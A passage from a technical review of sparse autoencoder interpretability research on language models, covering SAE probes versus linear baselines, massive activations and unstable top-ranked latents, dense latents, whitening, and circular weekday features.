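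With so many tasks, SAE probes would win some by luck. To allow for this, Kantamneni and colleagues chose the method with the best validation score on each task and tested it on new data, both with and without SAE probes among the options. When each task had plenty of balanced examples, they chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes slightly lowered average performance on the new data.

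With a thousand examples, a linear probe can find a good direction on its own, so an SAE shouldn't be expected to help much. A dictionary of ready-made concepts ought to help when examples are few or misleading. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024, the share of "yes" examples from 5% to 95%, and the share of wrong labels from zero to half. On average, SAE probes gave no improvement in any of these conditions. A last test used eight tasks in which the new texts differed in kind from the training texts. For example, one probe learned to detect the phrase "living room" in English and then had to detect it in another language. The SAE probes often did worse than plain logistic regression on these tasks.

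The living-room probe shows one way this can happen. Its eight latents included one for mentions of living rooms and another for "objects and materials related to scientific experiments". Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model rank the latents by how relevant their descriptions were, then kept only the top-ranked one. The AUC on the new texts rose by 0.024, and on a second task it rose by 0.052. The descriptions therefore helped somewhat, but the probe hadn't picked the right latents by itself.

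The selection rule may have hurt the SAE probes, because it compares raw strengths. Suppose one latent has strength 1 on every "yes" example and 0 on every "no" example, while another has strength 20 on half of the "yes" examples and on 40% of the "no" examples, and 0 on the rest. The first separates the two groups perfectly, with a difference in mean strength of 1. The second is nearly useless, but its difference is 2, so it ranks higher. Keeping 128 latents makes it less likely that a useful latent with low strength is left out, and the larger number did work better. SAEs with a higher L0 also worked better, which fits the claim by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso that most SAEs in common use have an L0 that is too low.

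SAEs had seemed promising for other purposes, such as spotting mislabelled data and misleading correlations in a dataset, but Kantamneni and colleagues got the same results when they looked for simpler methods. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the paper, they say that early results repeatedly favoured SAEs until a stronger baseline removed the advantage.

Other groups reported similar results. In 2025, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts on Gemma 2 2B. Four baselines detected concepts better than the SAE, including logistic regression and asking a language model. Prompting and fine-tuning were also better at steering the model towards a concept. At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that linear probes detected harmful intent in users' requests better than SAEs, including in requests unlike those in the training data, and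 needed little compute. Partly because of this result, the team announced in March 2025 that it would give fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority.

### What it means to lose to a probe

Some of the gap is expected, because a probe on the activation can use all the information in it, while a probe on the latents can use only what the SAE kept. The 2026 position paper by Peng and colleagues gives this as the basic reason SAEs do worse at detecting concepts. The gap may therefore be weak evidence about whether the latents are the right ones.

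Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, made a stronger objection in an online discussion of the DeepMind result. He argued that even an SAE that decomposed activations perfectly into understandable concepts might not produce probes that generalise better. He thought the experiments tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, which could be false for reasons unrelated to SAEs. He thought a fairer test would be to have people read descriptions of the latents and decide which ones a classifier may use. Marks and others had done this earlier, removing gender-related latents from a classifier that predicted people's professions. He acknowledged that simply deleting gendered words from the text had since turned out to work well too.

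Neel Nanda, a co-author of both the probing paper and the DeepMind post, replied that he was pessimistic because of several failures combined, including absorption and missing features. He would have accepted SAEs that performed nearly as well as the probes. A large gap suggested to him that either the SAEs had failed to find the right concept or harmful intent was not a single concept for the model.

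The second possibility matters most for the features a network uses. Another participant in the discussion imagined that the model represents something slightly different from harmful intent as the benchmark defines it, with a correlation of 0.98 between the two. A probe trained on the benchmark's labels would learn the benchmark's concept, while an SAE might learn the model's, which would score worse on the benchmark but better predict what the model does next. A fairer comparison would measure how well each method predicts the model's behaviour, such as whether it will refuse a request.

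This defence doesn't work on artificial data, where the true features are known. Probes also beat every SAE on SynthSAEBench, where the SAEs' latents were mixtures of the true features. An SAE that loses to a probe on a language model may therefore have bad latents, or good latents that don't match the benchmark's labels. I see no way to tell which from the probing scores alone.

One of the DeepMind researchers came to a more modest view of SAEs. He compared them to clustering, which can make partial sense of data without revealing the directions a model uses. Marks largely agreed and said he had always treated SAEs that way.

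### Looking for concepts nobody has named

Peng and colleagues argue in their position paper that the negative results come from detection, steering and removing knowledge, tasks in which the researcher names the concept in advance. The successes, they argue, come from tasks where the goal is to find the concept.

Movva and colleagues' main example uses news headlines and the number of clicks each received to find out what kind of headline attracts readers. They trained an SAE on embeddings of the headlines, selected the latents that best predicted clicks, and had a language model describe each one. The descriptions became hypotheses, such as that headlines about protests get more clicks. This method produced more hypotheses that passed a statistical test than topic models, counts of words and phrases, or prompting a language model for ideas, and raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

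A discovery is also easier to check than a detector. Once someone has the hypothesis about protests, they can test it by labeling the headlines for that concept directly, without the SAE. A latent that fires on only half of the headlines about protests is a poor detector, but it can still suggest the hypothesis.

In their other main example, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied how a language model writes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it" and the model's second line in "rabbit". At the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second, a latent for "rabbit" was already active, and interventions confirmed that the model was planning the rhyme. Few people would have thought to train a probe for rabbits at that point in the text. (The method was a close relative of an SAE that predicts the output of a later layer instead of rebuilding its own input.)

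The headline study shows that an SAE can find patterns in texts. It used the embedding model only as a tool, so this result doesn't depend on whether the model uses the concept of protest. Of the two studies, only the couplet study found a feature that a network uses, and it needed an intervention to establish that.

The distinction between known and unknown concepts explains the results well, but baselines are still needed. Marks mentioned an exercise in which researchers had to uncover a model's hidden objective, which is clearly an unknown concept, and searching the training data by meaning proved a good alternative to SAEs. The frozen SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues would be another useful comparison, since their latents are also easy to describe. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that SAEs may become competitive on known concepts and cite several recent positive results.

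Checking a hypothesis afterwards can catch an unreliable latent, but it can't reveal a concept that the SAE never learned, such as the subject's name in GPT-2 Small.

### False discoveries

A search through 32,768 latents may also turn up hundreds that correlate with any given label by chance. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, adapted a statistical method to limit the share of such false discoveries. For each latent, the method generates a decoy called a knockoff, without using the labels. The knockoffs have the same correlations with one another and with the other latents as the originals do.

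Enkhbayar applied this to a layer of Pythia-70M and 4,096 film reviews labelled positive or negative. He fitted one logistic regression to the latents and their knockoffs together, and computed for each latent

W = |weight of the latent| − |weight of its knockoff|

If a latent carries no information about sentiment beyond what the others do, it and its knockoff are interchangeable, so W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of latents with a strongly negative W therefore estimates how many have a strongly positive W by chance. Enkhbayar chose the lowest threshold at which this estimate, plus one, was at most 10% of the number of latents selected. The threshold was 0.158, and 129 latents exceeded it, so at most 11 had a W below −0.158.

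Enkhbayar chose the 129 latents from a shortlist of the 512 with the highest average strength. A latent's average strength is how often it fires multiplied by how strong it is when it fires, so the shortlist favours common, strong latents for much the same reason that PCA favours common, strong features. Seven of the ten latents with the highest W were active on more than half of the reviews. A rare latent that identified sarcasm perfectly would probably not have made the shortlist.

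Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the 512 latents carry real information about sentiment and that the rest are noise or coincidence. The first claim is reasonable, but the second doesn't follow, because a latent can miss the threshold when there are too few reviews or when a similar latent gets most of the weight in the regression. A latent for film titles may also have nothing to do with sentiment and still be a good latent.

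The 10% limit is approximate because it requires knockoffs that follow the latents' true distribution. Enkhbayar drew them from a Gaussian, whereas a typical latent is zero on many inputs and never negative. He also points out that the method finds latents associated with the labels, which does not show that Pythia uses them. Ablating the 129 latents and measuring the effect on Pythia's sentiment predictions would test this directly.

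## GPT-2 and Qwen: when one direction holds almost all the variance

The latents that hurt a network's predictions most when ablated can be specific to one training run, even though ablation is the usual test of whether a network uses a latent. Delisle and Tan trained several SAEs on each of ten language models, changing only the random seed, and ranked the latents by how much ablating each one hurt the model's predictions. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most important latents had no counterpart in the SAE from another run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents picked at random. Delisle and Tan traced the problem to the first principal component (PC1), which holds between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of these models.

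### Massive activations

A few tokens in a text, sometimes only the first, have activations with some extremely large entries, called massive activations. Early layers produce these entries, and their values can be almost independent of the input. They cause later tokens to attend to the token that has them, which makes that token an attention sink. Attention heads put attention weight on a sink when there is nothing useful to copy.

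Massive activations are rare, but they are large enough to account for most of the variance. Delisle and Tan found very large activations on about 1.4% of the GPT-2 tokens they examined, in a layer where PC1 holds 97% of the variance. If those tokens account for all of PC1's variance, that variance equals s²p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of tokens with very large activations and s is their distance from the other tokens along PC1. Solving for s gives about 47 times the typical distance of an activation from the mean in all other directions combined.

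The dominant direction appears during training. In Pythia-160M, PC1 holds 5% of the variance at the embedding, 59% at layer 2, 93% at layer 3 and 6% after the final normalisation. In untrained copies of the model, PC1 never holds much more than 5%.

The models do use PC1. Delisle and Tan replaced every token's component along PC1 with the average component. The perplexity of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B rose from 13 to about 4,600, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. When they instead used the average for each position in the text, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B predicted text about as well as before, so these two models need a massive activation on the first token but not its exact value. Qwen's perplexity still rose to 85.

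PC1, the direction PCA ranks first, also holds very little information about what the text means, even though the model depends on it. Classifiers trained on GPT-2's activations averaged 80% accuracy on four tasks, such as sentiment and news topic, whether or not the activations included PC1. Classifiers trained on PC1 alone reached 38%.

PC1's share of the variance depends on the data. Delisle and Tan used Wikipedia passages of at most 128 tokens, so first tokens were common. Leaving out the first token of each passage lowers PC1's share from 97% to 4% in GPT-2 and from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B. In one layer of Pythia-160M, the share was 88% for chunks of 128 tokens but 33% for contexts of 2,049 tokens. But in Qwen, PC1 holds 99.7% of the variance even without the first tokens.

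### Many ways to rebuild one direction

Along PC1, a massive activation is roughly av, where v is PC1's direction and a is the strength. One latent along v can rebuild it, but so can two latents that lean away from v on opposite sides. Take any direction u perpendicular to v and any angle θ below 90 degrees:

d₊ = cos θ · v + sin θ · u

d₋ = cos θ · v − sin θ · u

If both latents have strength a/(2 cos θ), their u parts cancel and the sum is exactly av. The noise latents in the earlier two-dimensional example could combine in the same way, but there u could lie along only one line. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, u can point anywhere in a 767-dimensional space, and more than two latents can sum to av.

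A penalty on the number of active latents would favour using a single latent for PC1, but using fewer than 64 latents does not lower the loss of a TopK SAE with k = 64. On tokens with very large activations in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen, about 63 of the 64 active latents pointed at least slightly along PC1. Delisle and Tan use the term "tiles" for latents that jointly reconstruct PC1 in this way. Each model's SAE had between 38 and 106 tiles, about 1% of the latents that ever activated.

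Random initialization probably determines which latents become tiles. A massive activation is so long that even a latent at 85 degrees to it gets a large input, so at the start of training the 64 latents that happen to lie closest to PC1 are selected. Two of Delisle and Tan's controls on GPT-2 fit this explanation. Halving k to 32 cut the typical number of tiles from 65 to 35, whereas doubling the dictionary's width left it at 64. Initializing one latent exactly along PC1 reduced the number to one, but the SAE then reconstructed the activations less accurately.

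Two runs that use different u directions will produce tiles that barely resemble each other. If the two u directions are perpendicular, the cosine similarity between a tile from one run and a tile from the other is cos² θ, which is 0.03 at θ = 80 degrees. Delisle and Tan say that a latent recurs if some direction in the other SAE has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. For these tiles, that would require θ to be below about 33 degrees.

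Cancellation also explains why ablating a tile does so much damage. At 80 degrees, each of the two latents must have a strength of 2.9a. Removing both leaves a squared error of a², since the whole massive activation is missing, but removing only one leaves 8.3a², nearly all of it along u, where the original activation had no component. Even when 63 tiles at this angle contribute equally to the reconstruction, removing one leaves an error of about 0.09a along its u direction. For GPT-2's massive activations, this error is about four times the typical spread of an activation outside PC1.

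The measurements are consistent with this account. For each of the 50 most important latents, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of its contribution perpendicular to PC1. This did 97% as much damage as removing the whole contribution in GPT-2, and 92% as much in Qwen. In Qwen, the perpendicular parts of the 141 latents most closely aligned with PC1 cancelled almost completely. Their squared lengths added up to 457 times the squared length of their sum, compared with a ratio of about 1 for random sets of latents. When Delisle and Tan removed all 141 latents together, most of the damage came from the part along PC1, as expected if these latents matter as a group and not individually.

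### Recurrence among the most important latents

The table shows how often latents recurred in another training run. The last column comes from SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained on activations without PC1.

| Model | PC1's share of variance | All latents | 50 most important | 50 most important, PC1 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 48% | 6% | 99.5% |
| GPT-2 | 97% | 47% | 5.5% | 73% |
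| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 66% | 39.5% | 94.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96% | 63% | 6% | 92% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 96% | 62% | 4% | 95.5% |
| Pythia-160M | 93% | 49% | 13% | 83% |
| Pythia-70M | 82% | 47% | 47.5% | 81% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78% | 58% | 87% | 93.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70% | 58% | 92% | 94.5% |

In the five most affected models, the paper's introduction reports that 5 to 11% of the 50 most important latents recurred, compared with 47 to 63% of the whole dictionary. The detailed results give 4 to 13% for the top 50. Across all latents, however, more important ones were slightly more likely to recur, and in the five models the usual pattern returned once the list included about the top 150 latents.

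Researchers often select latents from the top of such rankings, for example to trace how a model produces an answer. Delisle and Tan tested this practice on sentences in which the model must choose between "is" and "are". They picked five of the 50 most important latents, replaced their strengths with those from a sentence whose subject was singular instead of plural, or the reverse, and checked whether the model switched its verb. As a control, they copied strengths from a sentence where only a distracting noun had changed, which should not affect the verb. With the original rankings, the edit never worked on GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen. After they excluded PC1-aligned latents from the ranking, it worked on 9%, 32% and 4% of sentences, respectively. On Gemma-2-2B it worked about 65% of the time with either ranking. Pythia-160M never switched verbs under any ranking, so excluding PC1-aligned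 latents doesn't guarantee useful ones.

The ranking also depends on how researchers ablate. Setting a latent to zero on a token where it rebuilds a massive activation breaks the cancellation. Delisle and Tan also tried replacing a latent's nonzero strengths with nonzero strengths it takes elsewhere. With this change alone, 83% of the top 50 recurred in GPT-2, but only 27.5% in Pythia-1.4B. GPT-2's massive activations occur mainly on first tokens and are nearly constant, so the replacement was probably close to the original strength and left the cancellation mostly intact. Leaving the first token of each passage out of the damage measurement was almost as effective for GPT-2, raising recurrence from 5.5% to 70%.

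### What 99.96% explained variance can hide

Massive activations distort explained variance too. Let w be PC1's share of the variance, and let U stand for the share of variance that an SAE leaves unexplained. Errors along PC1 and errors perpendicular to it add up separately, so

U(total) = w × U(PC1) + (1 − w) × U(rest)

The SAEs rebuilt PC1 almost exactly. Less than 0.3% of their squared error lay along it, so the first term nearly vanishes and

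U(rest) / U(total) ≈ 1 / (1 − w)

For Qwen, w is 0.99888 and the factor is about 890. The SAE explains 99.96% of the total variance, and the 0.037% it leaves unexplained, multiplied by 890, is 33% of the variance outside PC1. A single latent that perfectly reconstructed only PC1 would already explain 99.89% of the total variance. GPT-2's factor is 32, so an SAE with an explained variance of 99.6% leaves 14% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. The formula matched the measured ratio to within 0.2% in every model that Delisle and Tan checked.

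The SAEs still did much better than PCA on the remaining variance. Delisle and Tan used a stronger form of PCA than usual, selecting for each token the 64 components outside PC1 that mattered most. Across the nine models tested, PCA left 21 to 64% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained and the SAEs left 12 to 32%, and the SAE left less on every model. The SAE's 64 latents came from a list four times as long as PCA's, which makes a close fit easier, but SAEs are designed to have a longer list.

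The size of the effect in released SAEs depends on how their developers prepared the activations. OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs normalise every activation to the same length, and on that scale the two scores differ by only 3%. When the same SAE's errors are converted back to the original scale, the scores differ by a factor of 10.9. Alibaba's Qwen Scope SAEs skip extremely long activations in training. Evaluated on all tokens, their error score outside PC1 was typically about 99 times their total error score. Excluding the 0.8% of tokens with the longest activations reduced this factor to about 1.03 in the early and middle layers. For Google's newer Gemma Scope 2 SAEs, the factor was typically about 2.

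### A penalty on strengths, or a separate place for PC1

The L1 penalty is smallest when one latent points exactly along the activation, so adding it to TopK should discourage tiles. When Delisle and Tan added a penalty of weight 0.3 on the summed strengths in GPT-2, recurrence among the 50 most important latents rose from 6.4% to 94.9%. The average number of active latents fell only from 64.0 to 63.5, and the error outside PC1 hardly changed.

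With the penalty, the number of partly aligned latents grew from 65 to about 1,300 per SAE, although the geometry suggests that a single latent along PC1 should replace the tiles. Partly aligned latents still made up 73% of the top 50, but 72% of them now recurred, compared with 3% before. The penalty seems to have made the chosen directions more predictable without reducing them to a single direction.

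The weight also needs tuning. In a different training setup for GPT-2, which limited the size of each update, the same weight of 0.3 left an average of 0.05 active latents per token, and the SAE explained nothing outside PC1. On Pythia-1.4B, a weight of 0.1 raised recurrence from 10% to 94%, while a weight of 10 reduced the average number of active latents per token to about 8 and more than doubled the error outside PC1. Ordinary ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty did not have the problem, and 95 to 100% of their top 50 latents recurred in each of the eight models tested. BatchTopK did only slightly better than TopK on most of the affected models. It keeps the largest latent strengths in a batch, and latents that fire on a massive activation have the largest strengths, so sharing the limit across tokens probably does little to suppress them.

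High recurrence doesn't mean that the directions are right, since two SAEs could learn the same wrong direction, like the one the L1 penalty favoured for feature B.

The second remedy, which Delisle and Tan call bypassing PC1, leaves the SAE's objective unchanged. They subtract each activation's component along PC1, train the SAE on what is left, and add the component back when they insert the reconstruction into the model. Among the models where the top latents had recurred less than others, recurrence rose to between 73% and 99.5%. For Pythia-160M, removing the top 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 components made no large further difference, so PC1 alone was the problem.

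Bypassing PC1 also improved the reconstruction, because it freed the latents that had been rebuilding massive activations. In Qwen, the error outside PC1 fell by 34%, and inserting the reconstruction into the model raised its loss by 0.065 instead of 0.115. In the other models, the error outside PC1 fell by only 0.8 to 4.9%. Part of these gains comes from the extra number the bypass uses for PC1. When Delisle and Tan reduced k to 63 to offset it, GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-2B kept 68 to 80% of the improvement and Qwen kept nearly all of it.

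One drawback is that the SAE must be retrained. Another is that a feature that overlaps with PC1 loses that part of its direction, as feature B did in the two-dimensional example. For an existing SAE, Delisle and Tan suggest dropping from the ranking every latent whose squared cosine similarity with PC1 is at least 0.01. This removes 0.7 to 3.9% of the latents but does not improve the reconstruction. The top 50 remaining latents recur 77.5 to 96% of the time.

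Bypassing PC1 had less clear effects on other measures. Descriptions of the 100 most important latents predicted their activity better after the bypass in GPT-2, Qwen and the Pythia models, but worse in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Classifiers built on 20 latents gained or lost less than one percentage point on average, so sparse probing again barely registered a large change in the latents. In DINOv2, an image model where PC1 holds 96% of the variance, the bypass lowered the share of all latents that recurred from 29% to 17%.

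### Latents that appear in only one run

Removing PC1 hardly affects the rest of the dictionary. Across nine of the language models, 47 to 66% of all latents recurred before the bypass and 44 to 68% after it, so 32 to 56% still appeared in only one of two runs. Paulo and Belrose (2025) had already measured this general instability in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of a feed-forward layer in Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random starting weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one to maximize the average similarity, and called a latent shared if its encoder and decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of its partner.

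By this standard, which is stricter than the one Delisle and Tan used, 42% of the latents were shared. In an SAE with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. Wider dictionaries and a higher k reduced the overlap, and longer training increased it. SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity. When nine SAEs were compared, about 35% of the latents in each had no match in any of the other eight.

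This could mean at least two things. Each SAE may find a different sample of a longer list of real features, since no dictionary is wide enough for all of them, or there may be no definite list, and each run divides up the activations in its own way. The unshared latents were often easy to describe, which fits the first reading. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well, although its cosine similarity with its partner in the other SAE was only 0.10. However, the share of unmatched latents fell slowly as Paulo and Belrose added SAEs, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero. This counts against the first reading, though nine runs are too few to be sure where the share would settle.

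Paulo and Belrose favour the second reading and describe SAE latents as a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the features a model uses. A 2026 study by Gerasimov and colleagues, which Delisle and Tan cite, suggests a position between the two readings. Individual latents often did not recur, but the spaces spanned by groups of latents mostly did, and the latents that recurred carried most of the information relevant to prediction.

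### Dense latents with a function

The tiles in GPT-2 are mostly inactive on ordinary tokens. Other latents are active on a large share of all tokens, which seems to contradict the purpose of an SAE, and some researchers have added penalties to remove them. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) argues that many of these latents represent something real. It defines dense latents as those active on more than 10% of tokens, and mainly studies Gemma 2 2B.

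They first tested whether dense latents are a by-product of training. They found the space spanned by the dense latents of an SAE trained on layer 25 and set the activations' components in that space to zero. A new SAE trained on the result learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the space spanned by an equal number of latents that were not dense, the new SAE learned about as many dense latents as before. Longer training didn't reduce the number either.

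This is good evidence that dense latents come from something dense in the activations, but weaker evidence that each latent matches a direction the model uses. GPT-2's tiles would pass the same test, since they disappear when PC1 is removed, but the particular tiles an SAE learns are arbitrary. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that dense latents may span the right space without matching the model's own directions, because latents that are nearly always active together can be mixed without changing the reconstruction.

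Most of the densest latents came in pairs, with one latent for each sign of the same quantity. The two latents in a pair had nearly opposite encoder directions and nearly opposite decoder directions.

Sun and colleagues then sorted the dense latents by function:

| Type | What the latents track | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text | Correlation |
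| Context | Which of a text's main topics is currently active | Steering |
| Entropy | How uncertain the model is about the next token | Ablation |
| Alphabet | Next tokens that share a first letter | Effect of the direction on the output vocabulary |
| Meaningful words | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | Prediction from parts of speech |
| PC1 | The first principal component | Cosine similarity |

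The strongest evidence that the model uses such latents comes from the entropy type, which lie largely in a part of activation space that has little direct effect on which token the model predicts. Removing the direction of one of these latents still changed the entropy of the predictions (how evenly the model spreads probability over tokens) far more than removing a random latent did. Most of the effect disappeared when Sun and colleagues froze the scaling factor in the final normalisation. This suggests the model uses the direction to change the length of the activation before computing its output, making the predictions more or less confident. Not every latent in this space had a noticeable effect.

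For the context type, Sun and colleagues steered the model towards one latent of a pair and had another language model judge which of the text's topics the continuation matched. In several middle layers, steering moved continuations towards the topic on which the latent had been active in that text. When they gave the judge examples of the latent's activity from other texts instead, 53 to 80% of its verdicts were "unclear", compared with 2 to 5% with examples from the same text. The latents may mark the current topic without having a fixed meaning, although Sun and colleagues couldn't exclude a general meaning that is hard to put into words. An interpretation method that looks for one description per latent would fail here even if the latent were correct.

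Only one pair of dense latents in Gemma rebuilt most of PC1, and the other dense latents were largely unrelated to the top five principal components. Delisle and Tan similarly found two latents closely aligned with PC1 in every run of their Gemma-2-2B SAEs. Dominant variance therefore doesn't explain dense latents in general. Sun and colleagues explain less than half of them and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features.

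A token's position in its sentence matters to almost every prediction, so there is no reason for the model to represent it only rarely. An SAE can represent such a feature with a pair of latents, but sparsity doesn't help the SAE find the right direction, just as it wouldn't for the two dense features of the small classifier.

### Equalising the variance first

Bypassing PC1 removes one high-variance direction. Whitening, the first step in ICA, rescales all of them to the same variance. It subtracts the mean μ from an activation x, expresses the result in principal components, and divides each component by its standard deviation:

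y = Λ^(−1/2) Eᵀ(x − μ)

The columns of E are the principal components, and Λ is a diagonal matrix of their variances. In Qwen's 3,584 dimensions, whitening would reduce PC1's share of the variance from 99.9% to 0.03%. In practice, researchers add a small constant to each variance to avoid dividing by a number close to zero.

*Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (Sarawatula and Klindt, 2025) tests whitening on SAEs for Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 or 65,536 latents. It uses five SAEBench metrics, including "removing a false cue" and "targeted ablation". The first measures how well ablating a few latents stops a classifier from relying on a misleading correlation, such as the one between gender and profession. The second measures whether ablating the latents for one class harms detection of that class more than detection of others.

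| Measure | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | TopK | TopK, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Predictions preserved | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.990 | 0.968 |
| Probing with one latent | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| Removing a false cue | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| Targeted ablation | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |

Probing scores improved by about 0.055 for both types of SAE, and explained variance fell by about 5%. The last two measures improved significantly only for ReLU SAEs. Sarawatula and Klindt report a 372% gain in targeted ablation, but the starting score was close to zero. On both measures, ReLU SAEs with whitening still scored below TopK SAEs without it.

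They explain the gains with a two-dimensional simulation in which two sparse sources generate the data. The pairs of directions that gave the sparsest strengths matched the true ones only after whitening. Like standard ICA, the simulation has no more directions than dimensions, so it doesn't cover superposition.

Sarawatula and Klindt point out that whitening, by treating all directions as equally important, also amplifies those that contain only noise, so some latents may be wasted on them. It is hard to judge how much this happened in their experiments, because by their description the training undid the whitening before computing the reconstruction error. Errors along high-variance directions would then still have contributed the most to the loss, and whitening would mainly have changed the encoder's input and the space in which the L1 penalty applied.

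Delisle and Tan compared whitening with the bypass, using 64 numbers per token for each. In Qwen, whitening cut the error outside PC1 by 39% and the bypass cut it by 38%, and the model predicted text equally well from either reconstruction. Whitening raised the total error to 2.4 times that of the standard SAE, while the bypass lowered it.

The similarity may come partly from the constant they added to each variance, which was one ten-thousandth of PC1's variance. The other 3,583 directions in Qwen have a total variance only about eleven times that constant, so the constant was far larger than most of their individual variances. Whitening therefore shrank PC1 greatly relative to the other directions but roughly preserved the proportions among them, which is closer to scaling down PC1 than to equalising the variance. On Gemma-2-2B, where PC1 is less dominant, whitening left the error outside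 PC1 slightly higher than with no preprocessing.

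## Days of the week and other features that need several dimensions

Whitening and bypassing PC1 both change the activations that an SAE has to reconstruct, but they keep the assumption that a feature is one direction with one strength. Days of the week are the best-known exception. In several language models, the activations for the seven days lie around a circle in calendar order, so it takes two coordinates to locate a day.

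### Finding the circle with an SAE

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines a feature of several dimensions as irreducible if no rotation splits it into parts that vary independently or parts that never occur together. The latitude and longitude of a place could vary independently, so they would count as two features. A feature for dog breeds, with a separate direction for each breed, would split into parts that never occur together. A circle is irreducible because its two coordinates depend on each other (when one is at its maximum, the other must be zero) and both are nonzero at most points.

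They then used SAEs to search GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for such features. An SAE could rebuild a circle from a few perpendicular directions, but two latents would then be active at almost every point. Sparsity penalises this, so they expected an SAE to learn many directions in the circle's plane, each similar to its neighbours. They grouped latents whose directions had high cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and plotted the results with PCA. In GPT-2, three of the groups formed circles with their points in the right order, one each for the days, the months and the years of the 20th century. Mistral had circles for days and months.

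Applying the SAE first and PCA second worked well here. PCA on all activations would rank the weekday plane very low, because few tokens are days. Once the SAE had isolated those tokens, PCA showed the circle in the second and third components. The first component mostly reflected how strongly the feature group was active, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

To test whether models use the circle, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of the 49 weekday prompts correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. On the 144 month prompts, Mistral got 125 right and Llama got 143. GPT-2 got only 8 weekday prompts and 10 month prompts right, although it has both circles.

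For each layer, they fitted a plane in which the activations at the day's token came as close as possible to seven evenly spaced points on a circle. They then set the activation to its average over all prompts, except in that plane, where they inserted the point for a different day. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying the entire activation from a prompt with that different day. When they placed the point elsewhere in the plane, including at distances from the centre that never occur in the model's own activations, Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle.

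The plane from the SAE worked too. The test measured how much the model still favoured the original answer over the new one, so lower scores are better. In layer 8 of Mistral, the SAE's plane scored −2.01 and the fitted plane scored −2.58. When Engels and colleagues applied the same two planes to layer 6, the SAE's plane scored −2.32, while the fitted plane scored 0.03, meaning the model favoured the two answers about equally. The SAE's plane may therefore be less specific to one layer.

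These interventions show that the circle is enough to determine the answer. Because they held everything outside the plane at its average, they don't show whether the models normally rely on the circle alone. In 2026, Feucht and colleagues reported that Llama reasons about cyclic concepts with base-10 addition.

### Seven points or a continuous ring

Engels and colleagues also looked for activations between the days. In Mistral, "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, as if the angle represented continuous time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this reading on three models and mainly reports results for Llama-3.1-8B. Clock times shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted it by similar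 amounts. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move out of the circle's plane, in the direction that separates late from early, changed it by one to two hours.

Uncertainty between two days didn't fill the gaps between days on the circle either. With prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation moved from one day's position straight towards the centre. At an even split it was 21 to 27% closer to the centre than when the prompt named one day with certainty. In ordinary web text, the activations for each day were widely scattered, mostly because the preceding words shifted all seven days together. After Gupta and colleagues removed that common shift, seven clusters remained.

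They also moved an early-layer activation around the ring at constant speed, and the model's output changed slowly near each day and quickly in between. This evidence is weaker because part of the pattern comes from the weekday words in the model's vocabulary, and they acknowledge that low sensitivity may not reliably mark the activations that normally occur.

If this account is right, each weekday has its own direction, with distance from the centre acting as its strength, so seven latents could represent the days with one latent active at a time. The weekdays would then be less of an exception than they first seemed. However, the directions are far from perpendicular, since evenly spaced neighbours in the plane have a cosine similarity of 0.62, and a list of seven latents wouldn't show that the days form a cycle. Colour, age and temperature are harder cases because they vary continuously,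 so an SAE has no natural number of latents for them.

### Covering a circle with short arcs

Suppose a feature's values are spread uniformly around a circle of radius 1, and an SAE represents it with n latents whose directions are evenly spaced. If only one latent can be active, the closest one fires. For a point at angle δ from that direction, the latent's activation is cos δ and the squared error is sin² δ. If two can be active, the two nearest latents reconstruct every point exactly, and an L1 penalty depends on the sum of their activations.

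| Latents | Angle between neighbours | Average squared error, one active | Average sum of strengths, two active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 0.182 | 1.27 |
| 8 | 45° | 0.050 | 1.05 |
| 24 | 15° | 0.006 | 1.01 |

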